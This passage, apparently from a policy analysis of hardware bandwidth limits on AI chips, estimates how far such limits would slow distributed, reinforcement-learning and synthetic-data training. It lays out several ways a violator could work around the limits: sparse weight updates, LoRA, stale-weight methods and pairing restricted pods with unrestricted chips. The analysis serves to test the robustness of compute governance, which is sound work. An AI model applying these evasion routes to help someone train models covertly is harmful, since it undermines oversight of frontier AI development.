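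*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", mainly because Google DeepMind found that training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It also argues that a violator could split a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit, and that inspectors might not recognize them as parts of one project. It therefore recommends combining fixed sets with mechanisms that track or limit total computing. Ansari expresses the same doubt and adds that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, has since been trained the same way.

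Scher and Thiergart expect training to keep needing more bandwidth than serving, so they expect some useful limit to remain. They acknowledge that the right limit may change, and that a large enough shift in how developers train models could make any limit ineffective.

The two positions apply to different limits, so they conflict less than they seem to. A hundredfold reduction would lower the example model's required bandwidth from 320 GB/s to 3.2 GB/s. At the 1 GB/s in the BIS example, the slowdown would be only about threefold, so the doubt is justified at that limit. But 3.2 GB/s is still about 26,000 times more than 1 Mb/s, so the evidence in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is not enough to dismiss a strict limit.

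Training still needs more bandwidth than serving text, as Scher and Thiergart's argument requires, but the gap has narrowed. In their 2024 example, low-communication training needed about 150 times as much bandwidth as serving. A pod of 128 newer GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token, needs about 2.6 MB/s for serving. Training the example model with Covenant-72B's methods needs 57 times as much, or only 3.4 times as much with 500 steps between exchanges. If designers set the bandwidth limit high enough to serve uncompressed text, they therefore couldn't count on it to slow training 100-fold. If operators compressed text to one bit per token, serving would need about 160 KB/s, and training would need about 900 times as much, or 55 times with 500 steps between exchanges.

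Past progress gives a rough idea of how long a strict limit might last. To train the example model at full speed over a 1 Mb/s link, developers would have to reduce communication about 1,200 times further than Covenant-72B did. From the first DiLoCo experiment to Covenant-72B, the reduction grew a little over fourfold in about two years and four months. At that rate, another 1,200-fold would take around 11 years, longer than most chips stay useful. But two experiments are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress could speed up now that Google is developing these methods for its own large runs. A violator willing to accept a slower run would need a smaller improvement.

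Rahman argues that capping the bandwidth of internet connections is unlikely to prevent secret distributed training, because regulators could not realistically police the caps when small groups of chips could be hidden among millions of ordinary customers. This objection does not apply to a fixed set, where the chips would slow their own traffic however fast the building's internet connection was. Rahman's figures therefore support a strict limit inside the hardware, as long as the hardware can enforce it.

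A designer could reduce the remaining uncertainty before choosing a limit by training the same small model on one group of chips, on 16 groups and on 64, with only 20 to 30 exchanges in the entire run. If 64 groups did little better than one, that would be some evidence that pods gain little from working together over a 1 Mb/s link. The designer would then have to repeat the test with larger models, because copies of a large model seem to combine better than copies of a small one. If 64 groups did much better even with a small model, the limit would need to be lower or the pods smaller.

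## Checking the limit against training that consists mostly of generating text

The training runs considered so far teach a model to predict existing text, and the pods have to keep exchanging updates to the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as answering users, so a fixed-set pod should do it well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list RL among the weaknesses of bandwidth limits, but they did not test it.

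### One cycle across several pods

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with RL over the internet. Contributors' machines generated the model's attempts at tasks, and one central cluster updated the model. A violator could copy this arrangement, using a single pod as the central cluster.

Each cycle starts with the generating pods, which all hold a copy of the model, receiving problems and writing attempts at them. In INTELLECT-2, they wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and coding problems, or 4,096 in all. A program then scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The updating pod collects the scored attempts, calculates a gradient and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights. The new weights then go back to the generating pods for the next batch.

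The update compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In its simplest form, the value of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r*_mean

where *r*ᵢ is its score and *r*_mean is the average score of the group. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. The INTELLECT-2 system discarded such groups and generated more.

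Sending the text takes little bandwidth. If every attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the maximum the team asked for, a batch would be about 82 megabytes at 2 bytes per token. Collecting a batch of the longer attempts took about 29 minutes, so all the generating machines together would send an average of 47 KB/s, less than half of what a 1 Mb/s link can carry.

The weights are about 750 times larger. INTELLECT-2 sent each machine a full 62-gigabyte copy at every step, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 Mb/s. At 1 Mb/s it would have taken nearly six days.

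### How much of training is generation

Generation takes up most of the computing in RL. INTELLECT-2's generating machines did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the updating cluster. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a generation time of 12,202 seconds per step, or 87% of the total, for Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It puts generation's usual share of the time at over 70%.

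RL's share of a frontier developer's whole training budget is much less certain. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from RL and other training after the base model was finished. This suggests a large shift toward RL, but it does not show how the computing was divided. If generation took 80% of RL's computing, it would account for 8% of all training if RL took a tenth of the budget, and 40% if RL took half. Generating synthetic data would add to either figure.

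A violator can also skip most of the other training by starting from an open model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained the open model Kimi K2.5 further on code and then used large-scale RL. The score on Cursor's own programming benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, compared with 63.9 for the best competing model in the comparison. The extra training on code would still be slow on a single pod, but the violator would not have to repeat the much larger run that produced Kimi K2.5.

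### Sending only the weights that changed

Generating pods don't need a full copy of the weights at each step, because few of the values they store change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why. Small adjustments add up in the 32-bit copy of each parameter, but the generating pods use only a rounded 16-bit copy. In the usual 16-bit format, a parameter has to change by roughly 1 part in 256 before the rounded copy changes. RL typically adjusts parameters by only about 0.000003 per step, so a parameter with a value of 0.5 would need around 650 steps in the same direction before the generating pods needed a new value for it.

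Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same from one step to the next in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They sent updates of about 108 megabytes over the public internet instead of 14-gigabyte copies of a 7B model, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly. A 1 Mb/s link could deliver one of these updates every 14 minutes. If INTELLECT-2's updates shrank by the same factor of 130, each would take about an hour to send over that link, or about three of its 22-minute steps.

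The method also works on much larger models. Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average update of 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes) for a 1,024-gibibyte model. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes that model as having a trillion parameters at 8-bit precision. Cursor compressed its updates to "a handful of gigabytes" for a model of about the same size. It generated attempts in clusters in the United States and Europe. Those clusters downloaded the updates from ordinary cloud storage and had no direct connection to the training cluster.

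### How often a trillion-parameter model could be updated

Suppose a violator trains a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, so a full copy takes 2 terabytes. If 1% of the values change in a step, the update is about 20 gigabytes. Sending updates less often makes each one larger, but not in proportion. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of values were unchanged after eight steps, so an update covering several steps might be around 40 gigabytes. The table also includes a 5-gigabyte update as a guess at what Cursor achieved. The last column assumes a training step takes 3.9 hours, as the Kimi K2 figures imply.

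| What each pod receives | Size | Time at 13.1 MB/s | Time at 1 Mb/s | Steps completed meanwhile at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 TB | 42 hours | 185 days | 1,140 |
| Changes over several steps | 40 GB | 51 minutes | 3.7 days | 23 |
| Changes in one step | 20 GB | 25 minutes | 44 hours | 11 |
| Changes in one step, well compressed | 5 GB | 6 minutes | 11 hours | 3 |

At 13.1 MB/s, every compressed update arrives well within a single training step, so the limit would hardly slow RL. At 1 Mb/s, the generating pods would always use an old version of the model. A 20-gigabyte update is 11 steps old when it arrives and about 23 steps old by the time the next one replaces it.

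A high-speed window every 48 hours would help the violator more than the 1 Mb/s channel does. At 50 GB/s, the full 2 terabytes would transfer in 40 seconds without compression. If the updating pod could send during the same window, the other pods would start with current weights, and those weights would be 12 steps old by the time the next window opened. A window that only lets data in would prevent the updating pod from sending them.

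The violator could also train only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention this as another possible way around the limit. If the added weights took up 1 gigabyte, they would reach the pods in just over two hours at 1 Mb/s.

### How old the weights can be

RL tolerates some delay because attempts by a slightly older version of the model can still show which approaches succeed. INTELLECT-2 trained on attempts from two steps earlier. In a preliminary test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved as much with delays of up to four steps as with no delay. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum of eight steps.

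Longer delays need changes to the training method. *GAC* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model with a delay of 16 steps. A method designed to correct for old data scored 53.7% across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for training without delay, while other methods scored four to five points lower. At 32 steps, ordinary training collapsed but the method designed for old data remained stable. *Stale but Stable* (2026) limits adjustments more tightly where the old and current models disagree most, and reports better results than fixed limits when the data is very out of date.

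*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a larger successor to INTELLECT-2, with 106 billion parameters, on up to 512 H200s. The system also uses old data but limits how old it can be. The generating machines load new weights in the middle of an attempt, so parts of the same answer may come from different versions of the model. The system discards an attempt if too many versions contributed to it.

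By these results, the 5-gigabyte updates would probably be good enough at 1 Mb/s, since the weights would be only three to six steps old. With 20-gigabyte updates, the delay of 11 to 23 steps would require something like the corrected method in *GAC*, and with 40-gigabyte updates, the delay would be longer than any in these tests. The comparison is rough because the teams count steps differently. INTELLECT-2, for instance, adjusted the weights eight times in each of its steps. Large models may also tolerate less delay, since Jaghouar and colleagues found that training became less stable as models grew.

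A violator could also make each step longer by generating more attempts before every update. The weights would then be fewer steps old, but the model would get fewer updates over the run.

### What the updating pod still limits

The pod that updates the model needs enough memory to train it, so a trillion-parameter model would fit on 128 Rubin GPUs but not on 128 H100s.

The updating pod's speed also limits how many other pods are useful. Suppose generation takes 4.5 times as much arithmetic as updating, as in INTELLECT-2, and utilization is 40% in training and 20% in inference, as in Scher and Thiergart's example. One updating pod could then keep about nine generating pods busy. An operator with 128 pods could use only ten of them, so RL would be about 13 times slower than on the same chips without restrictions. This delay is substantial, but much less than the 100-fold target.

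More pods would be useful if RL came to depend more on generation. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this, because on harder problems a model must make many attempts to find a few worth learning from. If generation took 64 times as much arithmetic as updating, one updating pod could keep all the others busy.

The text from all the generating pods also has to enter the updating pod through a single slow link. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, a pod writes 17 KB/s of text, so a 1 Mb/s link could carry the output of about seven pods. A pod of 128 newer GPUs could write about 2.6 MB/s, or 20 times what the link can carry. The violator would have to compress the text, or else score the attempts on the generating pods and send only the useful ones. INTELLECT-2 already ran its coding tests on the generating machines.

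Several pods could share the updating work if the limit were loose enough. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this with four groups that exchanged their changes every four or eight steps, as in DiLoCo. For a 7B model, each group sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange. If that scales with model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 230 gigabytes, which takes five hours to send at 13.1 MB/s but three weeks at 1 Mb/s. Eight steps at Kimi K2's pace take 31 hours, so pods could update the model together under the looser limit but not the stricter one.

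None of these limits on updating apply if the violator also has an ordinary cluster, because its older, unrestricted chips could do the updating while the fixed-set pods only generated attempts. A pod generating attempts would be hard to distinguish from one serving customers. Fireworks says Cursor's training and customer traffic shared the same GPUs. An inspector who measured only the amount of data might also mistake incoming weights for long user requests.

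### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. The generating pods can keep the same model throughout, so they don't need new weights. SYNTHETIC-1, an earlier project that Jaghouar and colleagues cite, collected two million worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. If each were 10,000 tokens long, the collection would take up 40 gigabytes, and a single pod could send it over a 1 Mb/s link in under four days.

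Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if most of the cost of training shifted to generating data, their limits would not stop it and might no longer slow it substantially.

The model that learns from the data still has to train somewhere. Suppose *g* is the share of a run's computing that goes into generating data, and the operator has *N* pods. If all the pods can generate at full speed but only one can train, the slowdown compared with unrestricted chips is

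*S* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *N*

With 128 pods and no generation, *S* is 128. It falls to about 77 if generation takes 40% of the computing, and to about 14 at 90%. *S* drops below the 100-fold target once generation exceeds 22%.

Smaller pods would restore some of the delay. For an operator with 16,384 chips, a 100-fold slowdown requires pods of about 98 chips if generation takes 40% of the computing. At 90%, it requires pods of about 16 chips, which is too small to serve the largest current models efficiently.
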